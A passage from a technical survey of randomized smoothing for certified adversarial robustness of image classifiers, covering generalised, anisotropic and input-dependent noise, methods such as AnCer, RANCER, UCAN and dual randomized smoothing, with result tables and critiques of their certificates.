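| ImageNet, consistency | ordinary | 49.8 | 36.8 | 19.1 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, consistency | double sampling | 52.4 | 39.3 | 22.6 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, noise only | ordinary | 41.3 | 18.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, noise only | double sampling | 42.7 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
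| CIFAR-10, consistency | ordinary | 50.9 | 32.3 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | double sampling | 52.5 | 35.2 | 15.3 | 6.5 |

The gains are consistent and require no extra draws, but the rows for the ordinary certificate are a weak baseline because they use the same generalised noise. Li and colleagues point out that standard Gaussian noise with strong training and the ordinary certificate does as well or slightly better.

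The gain from double sampling depends on how the network was trained. When Li and colleagues applied the generalised noise to the network trained on standard Gaussian noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. Networks trained on the generalised noise had better certificates overall but met the condition less well, so the second measurement added less. Existing training methods are all designed for the ordinary certificate, and Li and colleagues hope that methods built for their own certificate would close the gap to Gaussian noise.

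### Changing the exponent

Shu and colleagues kept double sampling but replaced the exponent 2 in the generalised Gaussian's exponential factor with another power, η. Their distribution, the exponential general Gaussian, has density proportional to ‖z‖^(−2k) exp(−½(‖z‖/s)^η). Without the factor ‖z‖^(−2k), η makes almost no difference, as reported earlier. When k is close to d/2, η changes the distribution of the noise length considerably.

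If the concentration condition holds, smaller exponents are better. They make the distribution of the length more skewed, which lowers the median of ℓ² relative to its mean, so the attacker needs a longer shift to push half of the noisy copies out of the ball. Shu and colleagues proved that exponents of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/50 also certify at least 0.02σ√d. They also computed the best constant for each exponent η and found that it rises as η falls, for nearly every value of d − 2k up to 30.

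On real networks the order is reversed. The second column of the table gives the constant μ in the radius μσ√d that the ball argument yields for very large d, with d − 2k = 8 as in the paper's ImageNet experiments. The other columns give certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, with double sampling on networks trained on noise with η = 2.

| Noise | μ if the condition holds | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
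|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.59 | 26.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| η = 1 | 0.43 | 32.8 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| η = 2 (Li and colleagues) | 0.29 | 35.2 | 18.8 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| η = 4 | 0.16 | 36.4 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| η = 8 | none | 36.8 | 20.7 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Standard Gaussian | none | 38.0 | 21.5 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

Shu and colleagues report a gain of up to 6.4 points, from 2.2% to 8.6% at a radius of 3.25. At a radius of 1.0, raising η from 2 to 8 adds only 1.6 points. They attribute the reversal to real classifiers not meeting the condition well. They also found that a larger η raises the vote share and gives a larger radius for the same votes.

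The best-performing exponent, η = 8, has no √d guarantee from the ball argument, because the median of ℓ² is then slightly above its mean. Standard Gaussian noise, which also lacks this guarantee, matched or beat η = 8 at every radius on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The advantage of double sampling over the ordinary certificate shrinks as η increases. Shu and colleagues suspect that no noise in the family can exceed the accuracy of the standard Gaussian.

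## 2021–2025: noise that differs between pixels

The noise distributions described so far add equally strong noise to every value of an image. But the object in a photograph is usually near the centre, so a classifier may tolerate much stronger noise in the corners. Noise is anisotropic if its strength depends on the direction, for example if it differs between pixels. Certificates for such noise follow from the existing ones by a change of coordinates.

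### A change of coordinates

Take any noise ε with a black-box certificate of radius R at vote share ρ. Multiply the noise by an invertible matrix A, so that the noisy copies are x + Aε. If A is diagonal, its entries are the scales of the individual values. The new smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every perturbation δ with

‖A⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R.

The proof treats the change of coordinates as part of the base classifier:

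1. Define a second classifier f̃(u) = f(x + Au).
2. Under the original noise, f̃ at the point 0 receives the copies x + Aε, so it has the same vote share as f has at x under the new noise.
3. The known certificate holds for every base classifier, including f̃. Its majority therefore stays the same when its input moves from 0 to any v with ‖v‖ ≤ R.
4. Moving the input of f̃ by v moves the input of f by Av. The answer at x + δ is therefore unchanged for every δ = Av, and these are exactly the perturbations with ‖A⁻¹δ‖ ≤ R.

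The proof does not depend on the norm or the noise, so it also covers radii computed by a numerical method such as UniCR. A tight certificate stays tight, because A is invertible and every worst-case f̃ corresponds to some f. If A is diagonal, the certified region is an ellipsoid for the ℓ2 norm, a stretched diamond for ℓ1 and a box for ℓ∞. The result still holds if a fixed offset μ is added to the noise, since f̃ can include the offset.

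Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *ANCER*, had already derived the Gaussian and uniform cases by bounding how fast the smoothed scores can change, and they credit two 2020 papers with a similar result for ellipsoids. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* gives the general theorem and describes its certificates as tighter than those from the rate-of-change argument. But the two formulas are identical for Gaussian noise, and they agree for uniform noise whenever there are two classes.

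### Radius and volume

Suppose an image has two values, and isotropic Gaussian noise with σ = 1 gives a radius of R = 1, which requires ρ = 0.841. Now use scales of 0.5 and 2 and assume that ρ stays the same. The certified region is

(δ₁/0.5)² + (δ₂/2)² ≤ 1,

an ellipse that reaches 0.5 along the first axis and 2 along the second. The table compares it with two kinds of isotropic noise at the same ρ. The last row has the same mean squared noise as the ellipse.

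| Scales | Area of the certified region | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3.14 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 3.14 | 0.5 |
| 1.46 and 1.46 | 6.68 | 1.46 |

The ellipse has the same area as the unit disc, but an ℓ2 attacker can leave it by changing the first value by 0.6. In general, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is R times the smallest scale. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states this rule for Gaussian noise and also states that the mean of the noise has no effect.

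The ℓ2 radius leaves out most of the ellipse, so Eiras and colleagues also report a proxy radius, which is R times the geometric mean of the scales. For ℓ2, it is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the certified region, which is 1 in the example. The 2025 paper calls this quantity ALM, for alternative Lebesgue measure.

The argument for measuring volume is that an attacker's ball is only a rough model of harmless changes. Eiras and colleagues show altered CIFAR-10 images that look identical to the originals and lie outside the best certified ball but inside the ellipsoid. A certificate that covers such images is more useful than one that doesn't. The paper also proposes a stricter criterion, under which one certificate is superior to another only if its region contains the other's. An ellipsoid is then superior to a ball only if the ellipsoid's ℓ2 radius is at least as large as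 the ball's.

The certified region's volume can be a misleading measure of robustness to an ℓ2-bounded attacker, especially in high dimension. If one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has scale 0.01 and the others have scale 1, then with R = 1 the proxy radius is 0.9985, but changing that one value by 0.02 moves the image outside the certified region. The proxy radius also overstates how far the region extends in a typical direction. If half of the values have scale 0.5 and half have scale 2, the proxy radius is 1, but the region extends only about 0.69 in a random direction.

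For the same ρ and variance, isotropic Gaussian noise is best by both measures, because neither the smallest scale nor the geometric mean of the scales can exceed their root mean square. Anisotropic noise can therefore help only if the top class gets more of the base classifier's votes under it, or if the classifier tolerates more total noise.

### Scales for each image

AnCer, the method of Eiras and colleagues, chooses the scales separately for each test image:

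1. Find the single σ that gives this image the largest isotropic radius, using an earlier method of Alfarra and colleagues.
2. Starting from that σ at every pixel, take 100 gradient steps that increase the proxy radius plus a multiple of the ℓ2 radius. Each step estimates the votes from 100 noisy copies. No scale may fall below the starting σ.
3. Run the ordinary certification with the final scales.

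The table gives certified accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained simply by adding Gaussian noise. The last two columns average the ℓ2 radius and the proxy radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero.

| Data | Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Mean ℓ2 radius | Mean proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one σ for all images | 51 | 27 | 6 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-10 | one σ per image | 62 | 39 | 14 | 1.117 | 1.117 |
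| CIFAR-10 | AnCer | 77 | 53 | 17 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet | one σ for all images | 56 | 41 | 19 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| ImageNet | one σ per image | 59 | 46 | 24 | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| ImageNet | AnCer | 70 | 62 | 42 | 1.810 | 1.981 |

AnCer improves both measures here. But on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that maximises the certified radius during training, it certified 34% of images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 40% for one σ per image.

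The ℓ2 gain is surprising because one would expect extra noise to hide more of the image. If m is the smallest scale, Gaussian noise with larger scales on other values is the sum of isotropic noise at level m and independent extra noise on those values. The ℓ2 certificate, mΦ⁻¹(ρ), is therefore the ordinary certificate for a base classifier that first adds the extra noise itself, so the extra noise can enlarge the ℓ2 radius only by raising ρ.

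Eiras and colleagues tested this by giving the isotropic method as many optimisation steps as AnCer. The isotropic σ was then about as large as AnCer's smallest scale, but AnCer's vote margins were much larger. They conclude that AnCer's noise is better aligned with the decision boundaries. A less favourable reading is that the optimiser searches for noise that makes the network more confident in the class it already predicts, without necessarily making it recognise the image any better. Because each image has its own noise, AnCer also has to store past inputs to stop their certificates from contradicting each other.

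With uniform noise on ImageNet, AnCer more than doubled the mean proxy radius, from 0.729 to 1.513, but barely changed the mean ℓ1 radius, which went from 0.729 to 0.730. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 from 58% to 63%. At a radius of 2.0, its certified accuracy was only 2%, compared with 48% for the best networks of Yang and colleagues. Eiras and colleagues used networks with σ only up to 1.0 because they lacked computing resources, whereas Yang and colleagues had gone up to 3.5.

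### Rotated ellipsoids

AnCer's ellipsoids can stretch only along the pixel axes. In *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural network certification*, Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon criticise the method for a lack of invariance and propose extending it. In *RANCER*, Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023) allow the ellipsoid to point in any direction by setting A = UD, where U is a rotation and D is diagonal. The theorem covers this case unchanged.

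A rotation for a CIFAR-10 image is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, which is too expensive to optimise for every image. Rumezhak and colleagues instead compute the Hessian of the network's loss at the image, the matrix of its second derivatives. Its eigenvectors give the directions in which the loss curves most and least, and these become the axes of the ellipsoid. The method then optimises the lengths of the axes much as AnCer does. Their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are:

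| Noise | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | Proxy radius 0.25 | Proxy radius 0.5 | Proxy radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One σ for all images | 56 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 1 | 0 |
| One σ per image | 38 | 15 | 1 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| AnCer | 75 | 43 | 7 | 77 | 64 | 29 |
| RANCER | 81 | 48 | 11 | 82 | 68 | 36 |

RANCER gains about five points over AnCer by either measure at most radii. But the baselines are much weaker than in AnCer's own paper, where AnCer certified 85% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 77% at 0.5. RANCER's results are below both figures, even though Rumezhak and colleagues took their network weights from the AnCer repository. The table is evidence that rotation helps in their setup, but not that it improves on the best axis-aligned results.

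Certification was also slow, taking 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.65 for AnCer and 4.2 for a fixed σ. The memory must store a rotation of 9.4 million numbers for every CIFAR-10 image, and each ImageNet rotation would have about 23 billion.

### Patterns, learned scales and generated noise

UCAN, the method in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, applies the change of coordinates to Gaussian, Laplace, uniform and other noise. It has three ways of setting the scales:

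- **A fixed pattern.** The scale grows with the distance from the centre of the image, following κ‖(a, b)‖² + ι for a pixel at position (a, b). Here ι is the value at the centre, κ sets how quickly the scale rises, and the norm can be ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.
- **Scales for a whole dataset.** A small network with a constant input produces one map of scales and one map of offsets. It trains together with the classifier, and the loss rewards both correct predictions and large scales.
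- **Scales for each input.** One network turns the image into an offset map μ, and a second turns the image plus μ into a map of scales.

The first two use the same noise for every input after training, so the theorem certifies one fixed smoothed classifier. The third does not certify a fixed classifier, because its certificate for an image assumes that the noise generated from the clean image stays the same when the image is altered. A deployed system receives only the altered image and would generate its noise from that.

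The methods with weaker guarantees have better results. With Gaussian noise and ℓ2 attackers, the fixed pattern improved certified accuracy by radius only slightly, and lowered it on CIFAR-10. The dataset scales gave a modest gain by radius and a large one by volume, with proxy radii of up to 6 on MNIST. MNIST digits have a black border that a network can ignore, so strong noise there probably adds a lot of volume with little loss of accuracy. That noise gives no extra protection against an attacker who changes the digit's strokes.

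All the headline results use noise generated for each input. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at the largest ℓ2 radius in each comparison.

| Data | Radius | Best earlier method | UCAN by radius | UCAN by volume | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.25 | 40 | 97 | 94 | 142.5%, by radius |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.25 | 23 | 65 | 57 | 182.6%, by radius |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 121.1%, by volume |

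For a single network, accuracy by volume can never be below accuracy by radius, so the two UCAN columns must come from different networks. The training loss has one version that rewards the average scale and one that rewards the smallest. Measured by radius, the gain on ImageNet is 100%, but UCAN was behind the best earlier results at radii up to 1.5. The paper's formula for accuracy by volume seems to imply that every perturbation up to the proxy radius is safe. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and elsewhere the paper calls the measure auxiliary and not a formal guarantee. The comparison table lists AnCer at 34% for a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, but Eiras and colleagues had reached 53% with other networks.

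The offset is another reason to doubt the main reported results. The generator takes the noise-free image as input and can add a pattern, the offset, to it. If it recognises a cat, it could add a pattern that the classifier has learned to classify as "cat", and nearly every vote would then be correct however strong the noise. The certificate holds the pattern fixed, so the radius would be very large, but it does not cover an attack that changes the image so that the generator adds the wrong pattern. The training loss rewards adding such class-specific patterns because it favours correct votes under strong noise. The paper reports that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for the high noise.

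The size of the radii also suggests that much of the classifier's information reaches it through the offset. The base noise has variance 1 and the generator's scales cannot exceed 1, so even with 100,000 unanimous votes, an ℓ2 radius of 2.25 requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.59 on every value. At σ = 0.5, the networks of Cohen and colleagues gave the right class even a bare majority on only 66% of CIFAR-10 images. UCAN certifies 65% at a radius of 2.25, where the best earlier method certifies 23%. The noisy images alone seem unlikely to contain enough information for this.

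The results for other norms use the same kind of generated noise and should be read with the same caution. UCAN certified 70% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with Gaussian noise, compared with 32% for the centre-weighted noise of Zhang and colleagues. Against ℓ1 attackers, the share of images it certified fell from 76% at a radius of 1.5 to zero at 2.0 with uniform noise, and from 47% at 3.5 to zero at 4.0 with Gaussian noise. These drops match the largest radii that each kind of noise can certify at variance 1, about 1.73 for uniform and 3.8 for Gaussian.

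### Models with many outputs

Some models, such as a segmentation model that labels every pixel of an image, make many predictions from one input. An attacker must use the same perturbation against all of these predictions, and the defender wants to know how many will stay unchanged. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses different noise for different outputs, and sets its strength in each region of the input according to how much that region matters for the output.

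This makes real use of the ellipsoid's shape, even against an ℓ2 attacker. As a simplified example, suppose a model labels the left and right halves of an image. The noise for the left label has scale 0.25 on the left half and 1 on the right, and the noise for the right label is the mirror image. With R = 1, and with l and r for the ℓ2 lengths of the perturbation in the two halves, the labels are safe under these conditions:

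- left label: 16l² + r² ≤ 1
- right label: l² + 16r² ≤ 1

Each label has an ℓ2 radius of only 0.25, so certifying them separately at a budget of 0.3 guarantees neither. To change both labels, the attacker has to violate both conditions with the same perturbation. Adding the two violated conditions gives 17(l² + r²) > 2, so the perturbation must be longer than 0.34. At a budget of 0.3, at least one label therefore stays unchanged.

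The noise for each output does not depend on the input, so the guarantee for every output holds for one fixed smoothed classifier. However, each noise distribution needs its own noisy copies of the input. Schuchardt and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods and, at the same time, stronger certificates, both for image segmentation and for node classification (labelling the nodes of a graph).

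## 2020–2026: noise that depends on the input

The noise level σ can also vary from image to image, instead of the noise's shape. No single σ is best at every radius. In the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, a smaller σ certified more images at small radii, and a larger σ certified more at large radii.

Different images need different noise levels. Suppose an image lies at distance 2 from a flat decision boundary. With exact vote shares, its certified radius would be 2 at any σ, but 100,000 draws cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8σ, so certifying the full distance requires σ of at least 0.53. If an image lies in a small region of its own class, the smoothed classifier may misclassify it with that much noise. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) cites earlier research in which raising σ from 0.12 to 1.0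 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on cats from 67% to 22%, while accuracy on ships was still 68%.

### A certificate for the wrong classifier

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each input:

1. Start from the σ used in training.
2. Estimate the vote shares from a few noisy copies (a single one in most of their experiments), and change σ by a small gradient step that increases the certified radius.
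3. After a set number of steps, certify the input with the final σ, using 100,000 fresh draws and the usual Gaussian formula.

For one image this lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368, and for another it raised σ from 0.25 to 0.423.

The resulting certificate has the same flaw as the one for UCAN's input-specific noise. The certificate at x applies to a classifier that uses σ(x) everywhere, but the deployed classifier reruns the procedure at a perturbed input x′ and may choose a different σ(x′).

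Súkeník and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample, illustrated here with specific numbers. The base classifier returns class 1 inside the unit disc and class 0 outside it. At the point (50, 0), the computed radius keeps growing with σ, so the optimiser raises σ until it runs out of steps. If it stops at σ = 20, class 0 has 99.99% of the votes and the radius is 77, so the certified region includes the origin. But at the origin, an optimiser that starts from σ = 0.25 reduces σ, and class 1 wins almost every vote. The certificate at (50, 0) guarantees class 0 at the origin, but the system returns class 1 there. The certificate would have been correct if the system had also used σ = 20 at the origin, because class 0 would have won.

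### Remembering past inputs

Alfarra and colleagues were aware of the problem and added a memory. The system stores every input it has answered, with its class and certified region. A new input can conflict with a stored one of a different class in two ways:

- **The new input lies inside the stored region.** The system gives it the stored class and cuts its certified region down to the part inside the stored one.
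- **The new input lies outside, but the two regions overlap.** The system keeps the new class and shrinks the new region until the overlap is gone.

No two stored regions with different classes can then overlap. But the answers now depend on the order of the queries, as the disc example shows:

| Order of queries | Answer at (50, 0) | Answer at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) first | class 0, radius 77 | class 0 |
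| origin first | class 0, radius 49 | class 1 |

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also lists order dependence as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Súkeník and colleagues also object that the memory grows with use, that restarting the system removes the protection, and that two devices that don't share a memory may contradict each other.

The memory also weakens what the certificate proves. With a fixed σ, a large enough radius at the altered image shows that the clean original would have received the same class. With a memory, if an attacker submits the altered image first, the system gives the original the same class when it arrives later, so the two answers agree but may both be wrong.

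Alfarra and colleagues reported clear gains in accuracy. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the best training σ and number of optimisation steps at each radius. The base classifiers are networks trained simply by adding Gaussian noise.

| Data | Choice of σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one for all images | 58.3 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | per image, at certification | 64.5 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 1.2 |
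| CIFAR-10 | per image, also in training | 66.5 | 50.4 | 29.1 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | one for all images | 58.2 | 49.0 | 37.4 | 19.4 |
| ImageNet | per image, at certification | 61.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 23.4 |
| ImageNet | per image, also in training | 64.2 | 58.4 | 41.8 | 25.0 |

They found no conflicting regions in these tests, so the memory changed none of the radii. Súkeník and colleagues argue that this is no evidence for the radii, because test images are too far apart to conflict. They estimate that one could classify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with hardly any noise, assign each a radius of 4 or 5 without any calculation, and still see no conflict. This argument seems decisive, because the memory makes the stored answers consistent for almost any assigned radii. The Gaussian formula therefore no longer justifies the numbers in the table. The same objection applies to AnCer, which uses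 anisotropic noise and a similar memory.

### How fast the noise level may change

Súkeník and colleagues then asked what one can prove without a memory. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at x′ = x + δ. The worst base classifier still returns the rival class where the likelihood ratio is highest, but with two different widths this region is no longer a half-space. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, it is a ball centred at

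x + δ · σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²).

If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, the region is everything outside a ball. When the two widths are close, the centre is far away and the ball's surface is almost flat near x. If σ₁ is 1% below σ₀, the centre is about 50 times as far from x as x′ is. A computer can use the noncentral χ² distribution to calculate the probability that a Gaussian sample lands in the ball.

In high dimension, a small change in the noise width σ can flip the answer even if the image stays the same. The length of a Gaussian noise vector varies by about 1/√(2d) of its mean, or 1.3% on CIFAR-10. If σ₀ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and the base classifier returns the rival class on the shortest 10% of noise vectors, those shorter than 27.26, then ρ = 0.9. Reducing σ to 0.492 makes half of the noise vectors shorter than 27.26, so the vote is tied. The tolerated change in σ is therefore about Φ⁻¹(ρ)/√(2d), which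 for ρ = 0.9 is 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2% on ImageNet.

Súkeník and colleagues prove a slightly weaker limit that is easier to compute. At ρ = 0.9, no x′ can be certified if σ₁/σ₀ is below 0.973 on CIFAR-10 or 0.997 on ImageNet. At ρ = 0.999, the limits are 0.953 and 0.994.

A shift of the image uses up part of this tolerance. For large d, with R the length of the shift and s the relative change in σ, the answer is safe approximately when

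(R/σ)² + 2d·s² < Φ⁻¹(ρ)².

On CIFAR-10, a constant σ of 0.5 certifies a radius of 1.55 when ρ = 0.999. If σ varies with the input, certifying even a radius of 1.0 requires every input within that radius to have a σ within about 3% of the σ at the certified input.

### A certificate for slowly varying noise

These limits still allow a σ that varies slowly. Súkeník and colleagues require the logarithm of σ(x) to change by at most r per unit of ℓ2 distance, and certify as follows:

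1. At distance R from x, the noise level must lie between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR).
2. If the worst classifier fails at some level in this range, it also fails at one of the two ends. Only the two ends need checking.
3. Compute the rival's worst-case vote share at both ends. The certified radius is the largest R up to which both shares stay below 1/2.

The radius is never larger than the ordinary one for the same σ₀ and ρ. Putting s = rR into the approximate condition gives

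R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(ρ)/√(1 + 2d·r²σ₀²),

and hence the following losses on CIFAR-10:

| | σ₀ = 0.12 | σ₀ = 0.25 | σ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.01 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| r = 0.02 | 1.7% | 6.9% | 21% |

On ImageNet, r = 0.01 with σ₀ = 0.5 would cost about two thirds of the radius.

Súkeník and colleagues set σ(x) to a base value σ_b multiplied by e^(r(distance − m)), where distance is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images and m is a constant. Isolated images get more noise, on the assumption that they lie far from a decision boundary. The average distance cannot change by more than x moves, so σ(x) meets the requirement.

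Alfarra and colleagues' optimiser raised σ from 0.25 to 0.423 for one image. At r = 0.01, a change that large requires a distance of about 53 between inputs, and an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are only 55 apart. The noise level could therefore vary only a little, and the results changed little too. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method beat a constant σ at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because certified accuracy fell to zero less abruptly at large radii. At 0.5 it was generally worse, consistent with the table of losses. Neither clean accuracy nor the inequality between classes differed significantly.

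Numerical problems kept the method from running on ImageNet. The method clearly beat constant noise on synthetic data designed to suit this σ(x), so a better function might help more on images. Súkeník and colleagues nonetheless concluded that input-dependent noise seems to have limited potential.

### Optimising the whole distribution

According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson and Sojoudi had argued that noise suited to the data must depend on the input and have a nonzero mean. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2022) formulated the choice of such noise as an optimisation problem in *Towards Optimal Randomized Smoothing*. Each input x may have its own noise distribution μ(x) of any shape, and the goal is to maximise the average certified radius over the data.

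Their certificate limits how fast two things change. Suppose that no score of the base classifier changes by more than L per unit of distance, and that μ(x) changes by at most K per unit in total variation. The smoothed scores then change by at most L + K per unit. If the correct class has a smoothed score of S, the certified radius is at least

(2S − 1) / (2(L + K)).

A network's L may be huge, but smoothing the network first with ordinary Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 gives L = 0.80. With S = 0.9 and a second layer of noise that doesn't depend on the input, K = 0 and the bound is 0.50, which is already looser than the 0.641 from the tight Gaussian formula. If the second layer is Gaussian and its σ changes by 1% per unit of distance, K is about 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and the bound falls to 0.36, so the dimension again affects the bound through K.

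The bound is linear in μ, which makes the optimisation manageable. Anderson and colleagues replaced the limit on the rate of change with linear constraints and solved one problem per data point. Each problem has infinitely many unknowns but finitely many constraints, and they proved that its dual, which has finitely many unknowns, has the same optimal value. The noise has to be interpolated between data points, and the certificates hold only if the interpolated noise also meets the constraints. They tested this theory of optimal noise on a network with two inputs and ten neurons per hidden layer, and it is not yet a method for images.

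### Choosing from a noisy view

The unsound schemes choose σ by looking at the clean input, which the attacker controls. A system can instead make its choices from a noisy view and include that view in the proof. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does this with Gaussian differential privacy, which measures privacy by comparison with a simple test. A step has privacy level μ if telling its outputs on x and x′ apart is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ apart. (Here μ is a number, not a noise distribution.)

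Suppose a defence looks at the image k times, with Gaussian noise of level σᵢ on the i-th look. What it measures at each look may depend on the results so far. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r gives look i the level r/σᵢ, and the squares of the levels add up. The whole sequence is therefore as private as a single look with

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²),

and the certified radius is the usual σΦ⁻¹(ρ). For example, one look at σ₁ = 1 followed by another at σ₂ = 0.577 costs the same as one look at 0.5. At ρ = 0.9 both give a radius of 0.641, so adapting the second look to the first costs nothing in the certificate.

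The noise levels in this theorem are fixed in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) relaxes this using privacy filters, which let the privacy level of each step depend on earlier steps as long as the total stays below a preset limit. The method starts from pure noise and runs a diffusion model that removes noise in steps, some of which are guided towards the input image. A classifier then labels the result.

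### Certifying the choice of σ

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let σ vary widely between images but not within a certified region. (The method is unrelated to the 2024 one with a similar name.) Their theorem says that if σ(·) is constant within distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary certificate at σ(x) gives radius R_c, then the answer is safe up to the smaller of the two. The proof needs two steps:

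1. Any x′ closer than R_σ has the same noise level as x. The deployed classifier at x′ is therefore the ordinary smoothed classifier with the constant level σ(x).
2. That classifier returns the same class at x′ as at x if x′ is also closer than R_c.

In the disc example, the noise level at the origin differs from the one at (50, 0). A valid R_σ at (50, 0) is therefore at most 50, so the certificate no longer wrongly covers the origin.

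The certificate from Sun and colleagues avoids the limits found by Súkeník and colleagues because it never extends across a change in σ. Sun and colleagues credit their freedom in choosing σ(x) to a proof based on rates of change instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the lemma gives the same radius when σ₀ = σ₁, because the worst classifier is again a half-space.

It remains to prove that σ(·) is constant near x. Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a classification problem with a few possible answers, and smooth that classifier too:

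1. Add noise with a fixed level σ_e = 1.0 to the image many times. A network, the variance estimator, votes on the best noise level for the image, choosing from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.5 and 1.0 on ImageNet.
2. Certify this vote with the Gaussian formula. Its radius is R_σ, since the winning noise level is the same everywhere within it.
3. Draw new noise at the winning level, let the main classifier vote on the class, and certify that vote to get R_c.
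4. Return the class with radius min(R_σ, R_c).

Suppose the estimator picks the noise level 0.5 with 80% of its votes and the main classifier then gets 97%. The radii are R_σ = 0.84 and R_c = 0.94, and the final radius is the smaller one, 0.84. The estimator's noise level σ_e must be at least as large as the largest candidate, or the estimator's sampling limit would cap the final radius.

Each of the two certificates fails with probability at most α/2, so the chance that at least one fails is at most α, whether or not the failures are related. The stricter bounds reduce the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 with σ = 1, 100,000 draws and 99% of the votes.

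### Training the estimator

Sun and colleagues run the ordinary certificate on each training image at every candidate level, using only 100 draws, to find which level gives the largest radius. The training targets are probabilities proportional to e^R, where R is the radius at each level. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give nearly equal targets. The estimator therefore learns to avoid mistakes that would reduce the radius a lot. A second training term rewards stable votes, so that R_σ limits fewer images.

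They then fine-tune the main classifier once at the noise levels the estimator selects. The theorem also allows a different classifier for each noise level, because only one is used within the certified region. The estimator can therefore select among existing networks, each specialised for one σ.

### Results and cost

The main comparison is with Multiscale, a method by Jeong and Shin that tries several fixed noise levels and keeps the largest one that certifies the image. All methods in the tables use the diffusion denoiser approach of Carlini and colleagues and 10,000 draws. The fixed-σ rows use an existing classifier without further training, whereas Multiscale and the dual method include fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracies, in per cent, are:

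| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

Sun and colleagues report that the dual method has relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, or about six percentage points at the first two. The dual method also beats σ = 1.0 at every radius, but the single level σ = 0.5 beats the dual method at every radius in the table up to 1.25. σ = 0.5 scores zero at 1.75 partly because of the small sample, since 10,000 draws limit its certified radius to 1.6 and the customary 100,000 would allow 1.9.

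The ImageNet results are similar:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

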